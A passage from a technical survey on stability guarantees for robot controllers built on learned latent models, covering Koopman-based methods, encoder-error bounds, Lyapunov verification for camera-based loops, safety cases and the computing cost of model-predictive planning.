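Shang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for discrete-time LQR. The plant is locally exponentially stable if the one-step error is at most L‖x‖ near the target and L is small enough. First-order matching satisfies this condition because the remaining error is second-order, so L can be made arbitrarily small close to the target.

Neither theorem provides the error bound. Strässer, Worthmann and colleagues (2024), in *SafEDMD*, obtain one from recorded transitions of the measured state. They fit a bilinear model, in which the effect of an input depends on the lifted state, and they force the model to stay at the target when the input is zero. With probability at least 1 − δ, its one-step error is then at most

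c_x ‖Φ(x) − Φ(0)‖ + c_u ‖u‖

The part of both constants that comes from learning shrinks like 1/√(δn) + Δt², where n is the number of samples and Δt is the time between them. Using a finite list of functions adds another part, which SafEDMD assumes is proportional too.

A semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation over matrices, then searches for a controller that stabilises every plant consistent with the bound. If it finds one, that controller is certified to stabilise the deployed loop from an explicit region of starting states. Computation time grows with the sixth power of the number of functions, so doubling that number makes the computation up to 64 times longer.

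On a simulated inverted pendulum with 6,000 noisy samples, the SafEDMD controller stabilised the target from inside its certified region, while LQR on a linear lifted model trained on the same samples did not. The guarantee for SafEDMD is weaker than a strict certificate here because Strässer and colleagues set both constants in the error bound to 0.0003, although 1/√(δn) alone is about 0.06 for this experiment and the theorem does not specify the factor multiplying it. They also expect, but do not prove, that the bound extends to noisy measurements. The lifted state must include the plant's full state, and they leave other liftings to future work.

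### Stable models of unstable plants

As the previous section showed, a latent model that predicts exactly must share any unstable eigenvalue that the encoder keeps. First-order matching at the target is enough to force this, because A J v = J A_p v = λ J v whenever A_p v = λ v, so λ is an eigenvalue of A if J v ≠ 0. A model that is stable by construction, with all eigenvalues of A inside the unit circle, therefore cannot match an upright pole if the encoder keeps the unstable direction, however much data it is trained on.

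Mamakoukas and colleagues nevertheless recommend stable matrices even for some unstable plants. Their reason is long predictions. After n steps the prediction error is the sum

e(n) + A e(n−1) + A² e(n−2) + …

where e(t) is the error that the model makes in step t alone. If A has an eigenvalue above 1, the early errors grow exponentially. In their simulations of a falling quadrotor, a finite-horizon LQR controller based on the stable model worked at every horizon they tried, while the one based on an unconstrained model failed at long horizons.

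The two results are compatible because the corollary allows a stable matrix to be an approximate predictor over a limited time. The type of plant may also matter. Near hover, a quadrotor's deviations grow only as a power of time, which a matrix with eigenvalues just inside the unit circle can approximate, whereas a falling pole's deviations grow exponentially. When Abuduweili and Liu applied the stable-matrix method to their four unstable plants, all 40 resulting controllers were unstable on the plant.

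### Building the match into the model

Abuduweili and Liu's remedy is called Tangent-Invariant Koopman (TIK). It starts from a trained standard model and a set of recorded transitions:

1. Fit a linear model of the plant, Â and B̂, to the transitions near the target by least squares, giving the nearest ones the most weight.
2. Compute the encoder's derivative J at the target.
3. Set the latent matrices to A = J Â J⁺ + W (I − J J⁺) and B = J B̂.
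4. Adjust the encoder and W to improve predictions, repeating steps 2 and 3 after every update.

J⁺, the pseudoinverse of J, satisfies J⁺J = I. In the product A J, the first term of A gives J Â and the second gives zero, so A J = J Â for every W. Training can therefore change W without breaking this equality. The remaining mismatch is between the pair Â, B̂ and the plant's true derivatives.

Under mild conditions, the resulting feedback at the target is exactly the LQR gain computed from Â and B̂ without any encoder. The learned coordinates therefore don't help if the task is only to hold a pole upright. Abuduweili and Liu acknowledge that any improvement must come from farther from the target, where the lifted model predicts large manoeuvres.

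Even at moderate tilts, the lifted controller did not beat plain LQR. LQR, using the simulator's exact derivatives, recovered a double cart-pole from tilts of up to 0.15 radians, while the lifted TIK controller recovered it from up to 0.06. On an upright double pendulum, LQR recovered from more than 1.5 radians and TIK from 0.40. Adding recordings of the controller's own recoveries to the training data raised TIK's limits to 0.15 and 1.50 radians, respectively. The same extra data without matching produced only 2 stable controllers out of 30.

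If a robot has several goals, the latent model's derivatives must match the plant's at each one. A linear latent model cannot do this if the plant's derivatives differ between goals, for the same reason that no exact linear model of the pendulum exists. Abuduweili and Liu add a bilinear term, which lets the effect of the input vary with the latent state. On a simulated arm with seven joints and six goal positions, this version stabilised all 30 combinations of goal and trained model, while the standard method stabilised 2.

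### Forty controllers against forty

The main test used four simulated plants that fall over without control, with ten training runs per method on each. The table shows how many of the controllers with a stable latent loop were also stable on the plant. One of the two single cart-poles was simulated with equations of motion and the other with the physics simulator MuJoCo.

| Latent model | Cart-pole (equations) | Cart-pole (MuJoCo) | Double cart-pole | Double pendulum |
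|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Koopman | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Standard with consistency penalty | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| EDMD | 0 of 7 | 0 of 6 | no LQR gain found | 9 of 10 |
| Deep Koopman with control | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Stable by construction (two methods) | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| TIK | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

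Prediction accuracy does not explain the differences in stability. On the first cart-pole, the standard models and those trained with the consistency penalty had almost the same prediction error over 14 steps, 0.013 and 0.012. Yet none of the controllers built on the standard models were stable on the plant, while all of those built on the penalized models were. The median size of the mismatch M was 134 without the penalty and between 0.09 and 0.34 with it, depending on the penalty's weight. Retuning the standard controllers by varying the LQR weight on control effort from 0.01 to 100 left 39 of the 40 unstable at every setting.

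The standard method is a weak baseline, however. Its loss rewards accurate prediction of the physical state and recovery of the inputs, but does not directly require the predicted extra coordinates to match the encoder's output for the next state. E2C, PC3 and ProCL all penalise a mismatch, as does the second row's method, through its consistency penalty, so that row is a better guide to how such methods might behave. That method still failed on 13 of 40 models, all on the two harder plants, because a small average error over the training data does not determine the derivatives at a single point.

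The decoder, which maps the latent state back to the physical state, also seems to matter. In a separate comparison, Abuduweili and Liu trained autoencoders with a nonlinear network as the decoder, as in many image-based methods. Only about 5% of the 37 controllers they could test were unstable on the plant. They tested each controller at its own closed-loop equilibrium, which may not be the intended target, so this figure is not directly comparable with those in the table.

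Plants that are stable without control were at lower risk, but controllers could still destabilize them. In one test, 5 of 20 controllers trained with various standard methods destabilized a damped pendulum, which would have settled on its own.

### Checking a controller from recorded data

The 40-against-40 result used derivatives from the simulator, which aren't available for a real robot. Abuduweili and Liu therefore propose a test that needs only recorded transitions. The test computes the closed-loop matrix from Â and B̂, bounds its distance from the true matrix G, and compares that bound with the smallest change to the computed matrix that would put an eigenvalue on the unit circle. If the bound is smaller, the fitted and true loops are either both stable or both unstable.

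A plant with one state variable shows what limits this test. Suppose its slope changes by at most L per unit of distance, and each measured next state is wrong by at most ε. A slope estimated from one transition at distance r from the target can then be wrong by

L r/2 + ε/r

The error in the estimate comes mainly from curvature far from the target and from noise close to it. The error bound is smallest at a distance of √(2ε/L), where the error is at most √(2Lε). With L = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, this is 0.0014, so the test cannot confirm that a loop is stable if its margin is smaller than that. Confirming a margin ten times smaller requires noise a hundred times smaller. Averaging over many transitions helps if the errors are random, but not if they all point the same way.

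Twenty TIK controllers passed the test in each of six combinations of plant and data. In a seventh, a double cart-pole with noise of 10⁻⁶, none passed, although all 20 were stable on the plant. No standard controller passed in any combination. No unstable controller passed in these trials, but the test requires a valid bound on the curvature, and the researchers estimated this bound from data. For data close to the target on the single cart-pole, the estimate was too low in 20 of 100 fits.

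On a simulated quadruped that had to recover its posture after pushes, the test was inconclusive in all 150 cases. The largest eigenvalue of the deployed loop was almost exactly 1, and feet that make and break contact violate the assumption of smooth motion. Matching also gave no advantage there. TIK succeeded in 67% of episodes, while a Koopman model with the same encoder and constraints but no matching succeeded in 77%.

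### What changes for camera images

All of these encoders receive the measured state and include a copy of it in their output. With a camera, J becomes the derivative of the whole map from the plant's state through the image to the latent state, and the output no longer includes that copy. The proof used the copy only to show that Jv is at least as long as v.

The exact result holds under a weaker condition. If first-order matching holds and J has full column rank, every eigenvalue of the deployed loop is still an eigenvalue of the latent loop. Full column rank means that every small deviation of the plant changes the latent state to first order, which requires at least as many latent coordinates as state variables. If some deviation does not change the latent state to first order, the detectability condition of the previous section determines whether feedback can stabilize the plant.

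The margin becomes smaller. The length of Jv is now only guaranteed to be at least σ, the smallest singular value of J, for a v of length 1. The condition for stability changes from ‖M‖ < d to

‖M‖ < σ d

A camera that looks along the track of a cart-pole shows the pole's angle clearly, but the cart grows only slightly in the image as it moves towards the camera. If the latent state changes by 0.02 for each metre of cart movement, σ is at most 0.02, and the allowed mismatch is at most a fiftieth of d. Moving the camera to the side of the track might help, but multiplying the encoder's output by 50 does not, because M grows by the same factor. A less conservative test is ‖M J⁺‖ < d, which measures the mismatch relative to how strongly each deviation shows in the latent state.

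Velocity causes a further difficulty. An encoder that receives one image cannot have full column rank, because the image does not depend on velocity. Using the difference between two encoded positions restores the velocity but brings in the past. For a unit mass whose motor holds its force constant between frames, the computed velocity obeys

v(t+1) = v(t) + (Δt/2) (u(t) + u(t−1))

even if the encoder reads every position perfectly. The next latent state depends on the previous input, which the latent state (h, v) does not contain, so no choice of A and B gives an exact match. Adding u(t−1) as a third latent coordinate solves this. The same effect may be one reason why a latent model that received the last five inputs avoided some of the failures in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*.

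TIK does not transfer directly to a robot that has only a camera, because fitting Â and B̂ and finding J all require measured states. Finding J requires them because the function from the robot's position to the camera image is unknown and so can't be differentiated. A designer could attach sensors during training and remove them afterwards, as Lee and colleagues did for their real cart-pole. The designer would have to record many small deviations around the target with the camera running.

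Strictly speaking, a digital camera's image is not a differentiable function of the positions of the objects in view, because the camera records brightness in whole steps. Without noise, a small enough movement changes no pixel, so the latent state stays the same. A controller balancing a pole therefore can't respond to a tilt until it changes a pixel, and can at best keep the pole close to upright.

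## Encoder error, unfamiliar images and proofs over a region

First-order matching guarantees stability only in a neighbourhood of unknown size. The SafEDMD certificate covers an explicit region but relies on the measured state. A robot that works from a camera needs a proof for every state in a stated region and every image the camera might take there. Designers often skip this problem. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) points out that they commonly assume an observer whose estimate at least converges to the true state. A learned encoder's estimate may not converge, because the encoder can make the same error every time the robot returns to the same place.

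### The effect of a bounded error

Take a plant with one coordinate x whose velocity the controller sets directly, as in the USB experiment, and put the target at zero:

dx/dt = −k E(image)

Here k is a positive gain and E is an encoder that should return x. Suppose it returns x + d instead, where the error d can vary but never exceeds e in size. With V = x²/2,

dV/dt = −k x (x + d) ≤ −k |x| (|x| − e)

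V falls whenever |x| exceeds e, so the plant ends within e of the target. No better bound is possible, because a constant error of e brings the plant to rest at −e. A higher gain speeds up the approach but leaves the final error the same.

If the plant is unstable, with dx/dt = a x − k E and a positive, the gain does matter. The plant then ends within

k e / (k − a)

of the target. With a = 1, that is 2e for a gain of 2 and 11e for a gain of 1.1. *Revisiting Certainty Equivalence* (2026) finds a similar floor under the final error of underactuated nonlinear plants, and it too depends on the controller as well as on the state estimate.

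Momentum makes the effect of encoder error worse, because an error that varies in step with the plant's oscillations can make them grow. For a frictionless unit mass in continuous time, whose velocity estimate comes from the same encoder, the worst possible sequence of errors moves the mass by up to 2.3e under ProCL's gains and up to 7.3e under the PD gains of Jaques and colleagues, which damp the motion less.

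In the one-coordinate loop without instability, the sign of the encoder's output matters more than its accuracy. V falls wherever E has the same sign as x, so an encoder that returns half the true position still brings the plant exactly to the target. But if the encoder is perfect up to one metre from the target and returns −0.5 for every image from further out, where it had no training data, a plant that starts at 1.2 metres moves away from the target and keeps going. The average error on the training images does not reveal this failure, because it is zero.

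### Lighting, moved cameras and hidden objects

A distribution shift is a difference between the training images and the images in use. Its effect on the loop depends on how it changes E. If dimmer light only scales the encoder's output by a positive factor, the simple loop still converges. If someone moves a downward-looking camera five centimetres sideways, every encoded position shifts by about five centimetres, and the plant stops that far from the position shown in a goal image taken before the move. A new goal image from the moved camera would cancel the offset.

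When something blocks the camera's view, the encoder's output may stop changing. If the output freezes when the robot is 0.2 metres from its target, a controller with a gain of 1 per second keeps the robot moving at 0.2 metres per second. After three seconds it has travelled 0.6 metres and is 0.4 metres past the target. Errors also arise when different positions look the same. If two positions ten centimetres apart produce identical images, the encoder must return the same number for both, so its error is at least five centimetres at one of them, however it is trained.

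An adversary can choose the image change that does the most damage. Suppose a linear encoder has weights of equal magnitude on all 12,288 values of a 64-by-64 colour image. If every value changes by the same small amount, the output shifts about 111 times as far when the signs of the changes match those of the weights as it typically does when the signs are random. Tests with random noise can therefore greatly underestimate how far an adversary can shift the output.

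Recent measurements mostly concern large neural networks that learned from demonstrations and compute motor commands from images without a PD law. These networks tolerate lighting changes fairly well. In *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, they succeeded in 90 to 100% of trials when shadows and colour temperature changed and when light intensity varied 500-fold, but they were sensitive to the position of the camera on the robot's wrist. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) also found that lighting had little effect, while changes of camera viewpoint reduced the average success rate of six models to 58%.

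*M-WAM* (2026) compares the two kinds of change on the same simulated tasks. Cutting image brightness to 30% lowered the baseline policies' success rates by 7 to 12 percentage points, and raising the cameras by five centimetres lowered them by 39 to 57. The success rate of the paper's own policy fell by less than seven points in either case. For the raised cameras, however, the researchers recalculated the calibration that this policy uses to locate points in space, so the policy was corrected for the change being tested.

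The light level in a room also doesn't reliably predict how bright the camera images will be. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) tested four policies on a low-cost robot arm before and after reducing the light 11.5-fold. The cameras compensated, so the images were barely darker. A safety test that records only the room's light level would overstate how much change the policies had tolerated.

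*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) changed the images while the robot was moving, in about 196,000 simulated episodes. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among six policies.

| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No change | 93–99% |
| Target object masked | 81–93% |
| Object's state looks ambiguous | 71–95% |
| Competing or obstructing objects added | 61–71% |
| Gripper or contact area masked | 16–72% |
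| One camera late, frozen or replaying old images | 17–35% |
| One camera view missing or replaced | 10–29% |

The high success with a masked target suggests that the policies had memorised where objects usually are, in which case the image of the target contributed little feedback. The benchmark supports this reading, because the policies succeeded despite distractors that resembled the target but failed when another object stood in the target's usual place. In 200 trials on a real Franka arm, two of the policies were again highly sensitive to missing views and unfamiliar layouts. The effect of old images varied with the task and the policy.

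### A guarantee near the training data

A single bound e for all images is hard to justify when errors grow with distance from the training data. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) allows for this growth. It assumes a known linear plant and an encoder that estimates only part of the state, such as the position, from one image. The controller combines the current and past outputs linearly, so it can estimate velocity.

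Their main assumption is that, within a radius r of each training state, the encoder's error changes by at most S per unit of distance. If the error at the training states themselves is at most R₀, then

error ≤ R₀ + S · distance

where the distance is to a nearby training state. The controller supplies a second inequality. Let D be the distance from the training states that the plant would reach with a perfect encoder, and let φ be the largest factor by which the loop can turn encoder errors into deviations of the plant. Then

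distance ≤ D + φ · error

Each inequality limits one quantity in terms of the other, so small errors keep the plant near the data, where the errors stay small. Substituting the first into the second gives

distance ≤ (D + φ R₀) / (1 − S φ)

The guarantee holds if Sφ is below 1 and the right-hand side is at most r.

Better damping can compensate for a worse encoder. The factor φ, calculated above for the frictionless mass, is 2.3 with ProCL's gains. If S is 0.2, R₀ is 1 cm and D is 10 cm, the mass stays within about 23 cm of the training positions and the encoder's error stays below about 6 cm. With the PD gains of Jaques and colleagues, φ is 7.3 and Sφ is 1.46, so the theorem guarantees nothing with the same encoder.

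The two inequalities give an error bound of (S D + R₀)/(1 − Sφ). The printed formula leaves out the S in front of D, which makes the bound too small if S is greater than 1.

In general, the condition on Sφ cannot be relaxed. In the one-coordinate loop, for example, φ is 1. An encoder with error d = −x has a slope of exactly 1 and returns zero for every image, so the plant never moves. Dean and colleagues construct a similar failure for a frictionless mass under an optimal controller.

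The method estimates S by sampling states densely around each training state and taking the steepest change in the error. The number of samples depends on the number of state variables, not the number of pixels, which makes the method practical for small plants. But the steepest slope in a sample may be smaller than the true maximum. The method's correction for this requires another limit on how fast the error can change, which a designer would also have to assume or estimate.

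The tests used simulated images of a blurred white circle, at 64 by 64 pixels, and of the view from a car's dashboard in the driving simulator CARLA. In both, the controlled object moved like a frictionless mass in a plane. Two encoders were tested on the dashboard images: a convolutional network trained on about 30,000 images with known positions, and a method that matched visual features against about 200 reference images. Over 200 runs per setting, controllers designed with the condition on φ kept the object near the training data. Standard optimal controllers designed without it drove the object away from the data until the encoder failed.

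The theorem treats the image as a fixed function of the plant's state. Dean and colleagues expect it to extend to disturbances that change the encoder's output by a bounded amount, such as mild noise. A new object in the scene or a moved camera changes that function, so the designer would have to measure R₀ and S again.

### Checking the states between the samples

Knowing the error near the data is not enough for a nonlinear plant, where the designer must also show that V falls at every state in a region. A Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a function can change per unit of distance, makes it possible to infer this from a finite grid. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, require that

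V(next) < V − L τ

at each grid point, where τ is the greatest distance from any state to the nearest grid point and L limits how fast the change in V can vary. The margin Lτ covers whatever might happen between the points. Their controller receives the measured state, and their plant model is a statistical one learned from data, so the conclusion holds with a stated probability.

The margin can make the test fail near the target even when the plant converges. For example, the plant x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) with u = −0.1 x converges from every state, and each step reduces V = x² by 0.19 x². The formula of Berkenkamp and colleagues gives L = 4.2 for positions between −1 and 1. With 100 grid points, τ is about 0.01, so the test fails everywhere within 0.47 of the target. Making the grid a hundred times finer reduces this distance only to about 0.05.

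The number of points also grows quickly with the number of coordinates. A grid with 100 points per axis has 10⁸ points for a cart-pole's four state variables, but 10²⁴⁵⁷⁶ for a 64-by-64 colour image. Proving a property of a camera-based loop therefore requires searching over the plant's states and bounding the images that the camera could take in each one.

*Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses a Lipschitz constant L to calculate a safe radius around each sample instead of fixing the grid first. If the decrease condition holds at a sample with margin m, it also holds within a distance of m/L. Samples with larger margins therefore cover more of the region, but covering a high-dimensional region still takes very many samples.

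### Searching for a counterexample

Chang and colleagues replaced the grid with a solver-based falsifier. After each round of training on the empirical Lyapunov risk, the falsifier searches the entire region for a state where V is not positive or does not decrease. If it finds one, the method adds that state to its samples and trains again. The procedure ends when the search finds no such state.

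The falsifier, a program called dReal, treats the search as a logical question about real numbers. It may report a violation where there is none, because it allows a small numerical tolerance. But if it reports no violation, none exists in the region it searched, so false alarms add time but don't undermine the proof.

The search leaves out a small ball around the target, where V and its rate of change are both close to zero and numerical errors could determine the result. Chang and colleagues consider disturbances inside this ball physically insignificant. That is debatable for their two-link arm, where the ball's radius is 0.1 and the certified region's is only 0.5. A separate argument can cover the ball. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) uses an analytical bound near the target and a solver for the rest of the region.

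Computation time rose steeply with the difficulty of the system being controlled. Learning took about 235 times as long for the two-link arm, which has four state variables, as for a pendulum, which has two, and the search took about 760 times as long. For the arm and a six-variable model of a ducted fan, the researchers also had to relax the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in the solver. All of these controllers received the exact physical state.

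### Bounds instead of points

Newer verifiers calculate what a function can do over a whole box of states at once. Tedrake's example from the first section shows how this works. There,

dV/dt = −x² + x⁴

which is negative for every x between 0.1 and 0.9. To prove it without testing points, bound each term separately. Over this interval −x² is at most −0.01 and x⁴ is at most 0.66, so their sum is at most 0.65. This bound is correct but useless, because it is positive.

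Splitting the interval tightens the bounds. Between 0.5 and 0.7, −x² is at most −0.25 and x⁴ is at most 0.2401, so dV/dt is below −0.009. Repeatedly halving the pieces that fail proves the result for the entire interval with six pieces, the shortest of them near 0.9. Any piece that includes zero fails, however short it is, because the bound on −x² there is zero while the bound on x⁴ is positive. This is again why such proofs leave out the target.

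For a neural network, the verifier passes linear upper and lower bounds from layer to layer, which are usually tighter than separate intervals. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) shows how to run this check on the states between two levels of V. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) notes that interval bounds are often too loose to prove anything over large regions. It also bounds the network's derivatives, so the search needs fewer pieces.

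*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to controllers that do not receive the full state. The controller uses an observer, as in Lee and colleagues' pole-balancing experiment, but a neural network calculates the correction from each measurement. V must then depend on the estimation error as well as the plant's state, which doubles the number of variables.

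Yang and colleagues also changed the condition that the verifier checks. Earlier methods required V to fall across a whole box, including corners from which the plant may never return. The new condition requires V to fall only where it is below a level ρ, along with a proof that the next state stays in the box. This makes the certified region larger. During training, they look for violations with a gradient-based search that takes little compute, and they run the full verifier only after training.

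Yang and colleagues verified two controllers that use simple sensors, and they leave images to future work. One controller balanced a simulated pendulum from its angle alone, with a motor that could produce only a third of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. The other kept a two-dimensional quadrotor at a constant height using six lidar distances. Verification took 94 seconds for the pendulum and 8.9 hours for the quadrotor, whose control loop had eight variables. The proofs assume exact sensor readings and an exact plant model, with uncertainty only in the starting state.

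A lidar is easier to verify than a camera because its reading follows a short formula, in this case the quadrotor's height divided by the cosine of the ray's angle, with a cutoff at five metres. Proving stability is hard enough to be used as a benchmark even without a sensor. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a Lyapunov problem with a two-dimensional quadrotor, but a small neural network approximates the quadrotor's dynamics, so a proof applies to that approximation.

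### A learned model in place of the camera

According to *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026), few studies of closed loops handle camera images directly, because images are unstructured and high-dimensional. Those that do usually replace the camera with a learned function that generates an image for any given state. A verifier can then bound this function together with the encoder, the controller and the plant.

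*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports the most advanced result of this kind. The system is a simulated car that must stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. An encoder estimates the distance from a 32-by-32 image, and the controller uses that estimate and the car's true speed to set the brakes 20 times per second. The paper proves that the car stops in time, but not that a target is Lyapunov stable.

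The researchers' camera model takes as input the state and a few numbers for physical conditions such as lighting. The proof covers every combination of these numbers within set ranges, even if conditions change between frames. The researchers divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. For each cell, they first simulated many starts to look for a collision. If they found none, they bounded all possible motions forwards from the cell and, if that was inconclusive, also backwards from the collision.

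| Camera model | Proved safe | Collision found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier greyscale model, earlier verifier | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Earlier greyscale model, new verifier | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New colour model, new verifier | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Most of the collisions would happen with any controller, so encoder error did not cause them. Under full braking the simulated car decelerates at 7.9 m/s², so it needs 57 metres to stop from 30 m/s. No controller could stop in time from about 32% of the starting states, and the verifier found collisions in about 35% of the cells. The remaining 3% include cells that contain both safe and unsafe states, because a single collision marks the whole cell as unsafe.

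Using the same resolution in four state variables would take about ten million GPU-hours, at about 0.1 GPU-hours per cell. A method that starts with large cells and splits only the difficult ones would need fewer, but these proofs are still far from covering a robot arm with six joints.

Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates their model to the camera it replaces. They compared its images with held-out images from a driving simulator, not a real camera. The new model scored 0.82 for similarity in scene structure, against 0.49 for the earlier one, where 1 is a perfect match. For the colour version, they also replaced the benchmark's original encoder with one that is easier to verify but less than half as accurate at estimating distance.

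*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a camera model that generates exactly one image for each state. The calculated sets of reachable states were 2 to 637 times smaller than those from an earlier model that allows images of the same state to vary. They are smaller partly because the new model leaves out this variation, so they do not cover changes in lighting. These certificates, too, hold only for the control loop that contains the camera model.

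As in the simple loop at the start of this section, such a proof could apply to a real camera if the encoder's output for the real image always lies within e of its output for the modelled image. The designer can then include the difference in the proof as a disturbance of at most e. A good similarity score is not enough to determine e, because it averages over pixels and images. Conformal prediction can bound the error with a stated probability, but only in conditions like those the data came from.

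### Regions of attraction estimated from recordings

Another approach needs neither a camera model nor the plant's equations. Aladin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *V-MORALS*, estimate a region of attraction from recorded image sequences of a plant under a fixed controller, each labelled as a success or a failure. The method has five steps:

1. Turn each image into a black-and-white mask that shows only the robot.
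2. Train a latent dynamics model together with an encoder that compresses several consecutive masks into two or three latent coordinates. An additional loss pulls the latent states of successful runs together and pushes those of failed runs away from them.
3. Divide the latent space into cells, keeping those that contain recorded data and their neighbours.
4. Run the latent dynamics model from the corners of each cell, and draw an arrow to every cell within a certain distance of the predictions.
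5. Find the groups of cells that the arrows never leave. The region of attraction of such a group consists of all the cells from which a path of arrows leads to it.

The method predicts the outcome of a new run by encoding the run's first few frames and looking up the cell. The table shows how well this worked on held-out simulated runs. Precision is the share of predicted successes that succeeded, and recall is the share of actual successes that the method predicted.

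| Plant and controller | Precision, 2 coordinates | Recall, 2 coordinates | Precision, 3 coordinates | Recall, 3 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.91 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Cart-pole, LQR | 0.29 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Cart-pole, controller using images | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Acrobot, controller using images | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Pendulum, LQR | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

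With two latent coordinates, about 70% of the successes predicted for the LQR cart-pole were actually failures. With three coordinates, all the predicted successes were correct, but the published fractions are consistent with as few as 32 predictions of success. Getting 32 out of 32 right is compatible with a true precision as low as 89%.

The paper overstates its result when it describes the regions as a formal guarantee of the outcome. The arrows come from the latent loop, and there is no bound on how much the latent dynamics model differs from the plant. A cell can also belong to two regions under the paper's definition, if one path of arrows leads to success and another to failure. A guarantee would require every path from the cell to end in success.

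The masks remove the lighting and background changes that cause problems in real camera images. When Aladin and colleagues trained and tested the three-coordinate humanoid model on noisy images instead, its F-score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.84 to 0.30. They have not yet tested the method on images of real robots.

### Use in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a machine is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated surroundings. A bound like that of Dean and colleagues can add a number that trials alone cannot provide. If the plant provably stays within 23 cm of its planned positions, an engineer can keep fixed obstacles more than 23 cm from those positions. The braking proof identifies combinations of speed and distance that the operator should forbid. V-MORALS could flag doubtful starting positions for a person to check,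 although it would also reject roughly three in ten good ones.

Each of these uses depends on conditions that can change after installation. The safety case would need a way to detect when someone has bumped the camera or the plant has left the region the proof covers. It would also need evidence about faults outside the model, such as a broken motor or a wrong goal image.

The most serious omission from these guarantees is people in the workspace. V measures the distance to the target, not to a person, so an arm can satisfy Lyapunov's theorem while it moves through the place where someone is standing. Chang and colleagues note that Lyapunov's conditions alone do not ensure safety, because the plant can stray far from the target before it returns. An arm under a PD law also keeps pushing against a person who blocks it, and if the controller has an integral term, windup makes the force grow.

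The encoder may also discard a person in the image. The masks in V-MORALS delete everything except the robot, and NewtonianVAE has only one latent coordinate per motor, which leaves none for a bystander. A proof that the robot avoids a set of unsafe states could in principle include people, as the braking proof includes the obstacle, but it would need a model of how they look and move. Designers therefore use separate protection, such as limits on speed and force or a scanner that stops the arm when someone comes near. Stopping an unstable robot needs its own analysis too, since a balancing robot falls over when its motors switch off.

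## Comparison with model-predictive control

A planner can use the same encoder and latent dynamics model as a fixed control law, so the choice between them can be made after the latent space is trained. Jaques and colleagues argue for the fixed law, calling the usual separation of model and controller, which leaves control to a planner, "computationally expensive and often unnecessary". A fixed law also seems easier to analyse, and it does not search for inputs that score well only in the model. However, planners can enforce limits on force and position, and some have balanced a pole in latent spaces where a fixed law could not.

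### Computing time

Many latent planners use the cross-entropy method (CEM), which works as follows:

1. Draw a set of input sequences from a Gaussian distribution.
2. Run the latent dynamics model on each sequence and compute the predicted cost.
3. Keep the sequences with the lowest cost, and move the Gaussian's mean and spread to match them.
4. Repeat these steps a fixed number of times.
5. Apply the first input, or the first few, of the final mean sequence.

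PlaNet, a planner that works from camera images, uses the cross-entropy method (Hafner et al., *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, 2018). According to *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning* (2020), PlaNet draws 1,000 action sequences in each of 10 iterations, or 10,000 per decision. Each sequence requires one model evaluation for every step of the horizon. With a 12-step horizon, a decision therefore takes 120,000 evaluations, whereas a PD law needs one subtraction and one multiplication for each gain.

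This amount of computation has limited research as well as robots. *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (2020) compared PlaNet with slower models and had to cut the 1,000 sequences to 128 to make the comparison feasible. *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning*, whose method reuses good sequences from earlier searches, also tests a budget of 366 sequences per decision.

LeWorldModel, whose encoder receives only images, is a more recent example. Its released planner draws 300 sequences in each of 30 iterations and looks five model steps ahead, which requires 45,000 model evaluations. Each model step covers five control inputs, so one plan covers 25. A graphics processor can evaluate the 300 sequences of an iteration in parallel, so the planner needs only 150 batched evaluations in sequence. Maes and colleagues report that a complete plan takes less than a second, up to 48 times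 faster than with DINO-WM, a latent model with a large pretrained image encoder that represents each image with about 200 times as many tokens.

A controller that takes a second to compute each plan may be acceptable for pushing a block across a table, but it is too slow to balance a one-metre pole, which would be falling before the plan was ready.

Planning can be much faster with a small model and no camera. Abuduweili and Liu had a simulated cart-pole swing up and balance its pole within limits on force and track length. Their encoder received the measured state. The planner used model-predictive path integral control (MPPI), which also samples input sequences but averages them with weights that favour low cost. The table gives the share of successful swing-ups at different limits on planning time per step.

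| Model used for planning | 2 ms | 1 ms | 0.5 ms | 0.25 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIK (matched to the plant at the target) | 100% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Neural network | 91% | 91% | 91% | too slow |
| Fitted linear model | 50% | 33% | 25% | 8% |
| Standard Koopman | 17% | 15% | 7% | 6% |

The cart-pole takes a new input every 20 milliseconds, so the shortest planning time is about one eightieth of that interval. The comparison somewhat favours TIK, because the researchers tuned the planner's sampling for it and left the other models at default settings. Still, the 88% result shows that planning can be fast. With a camera, the image encoder adds a delay to both planning and a fixed control law.

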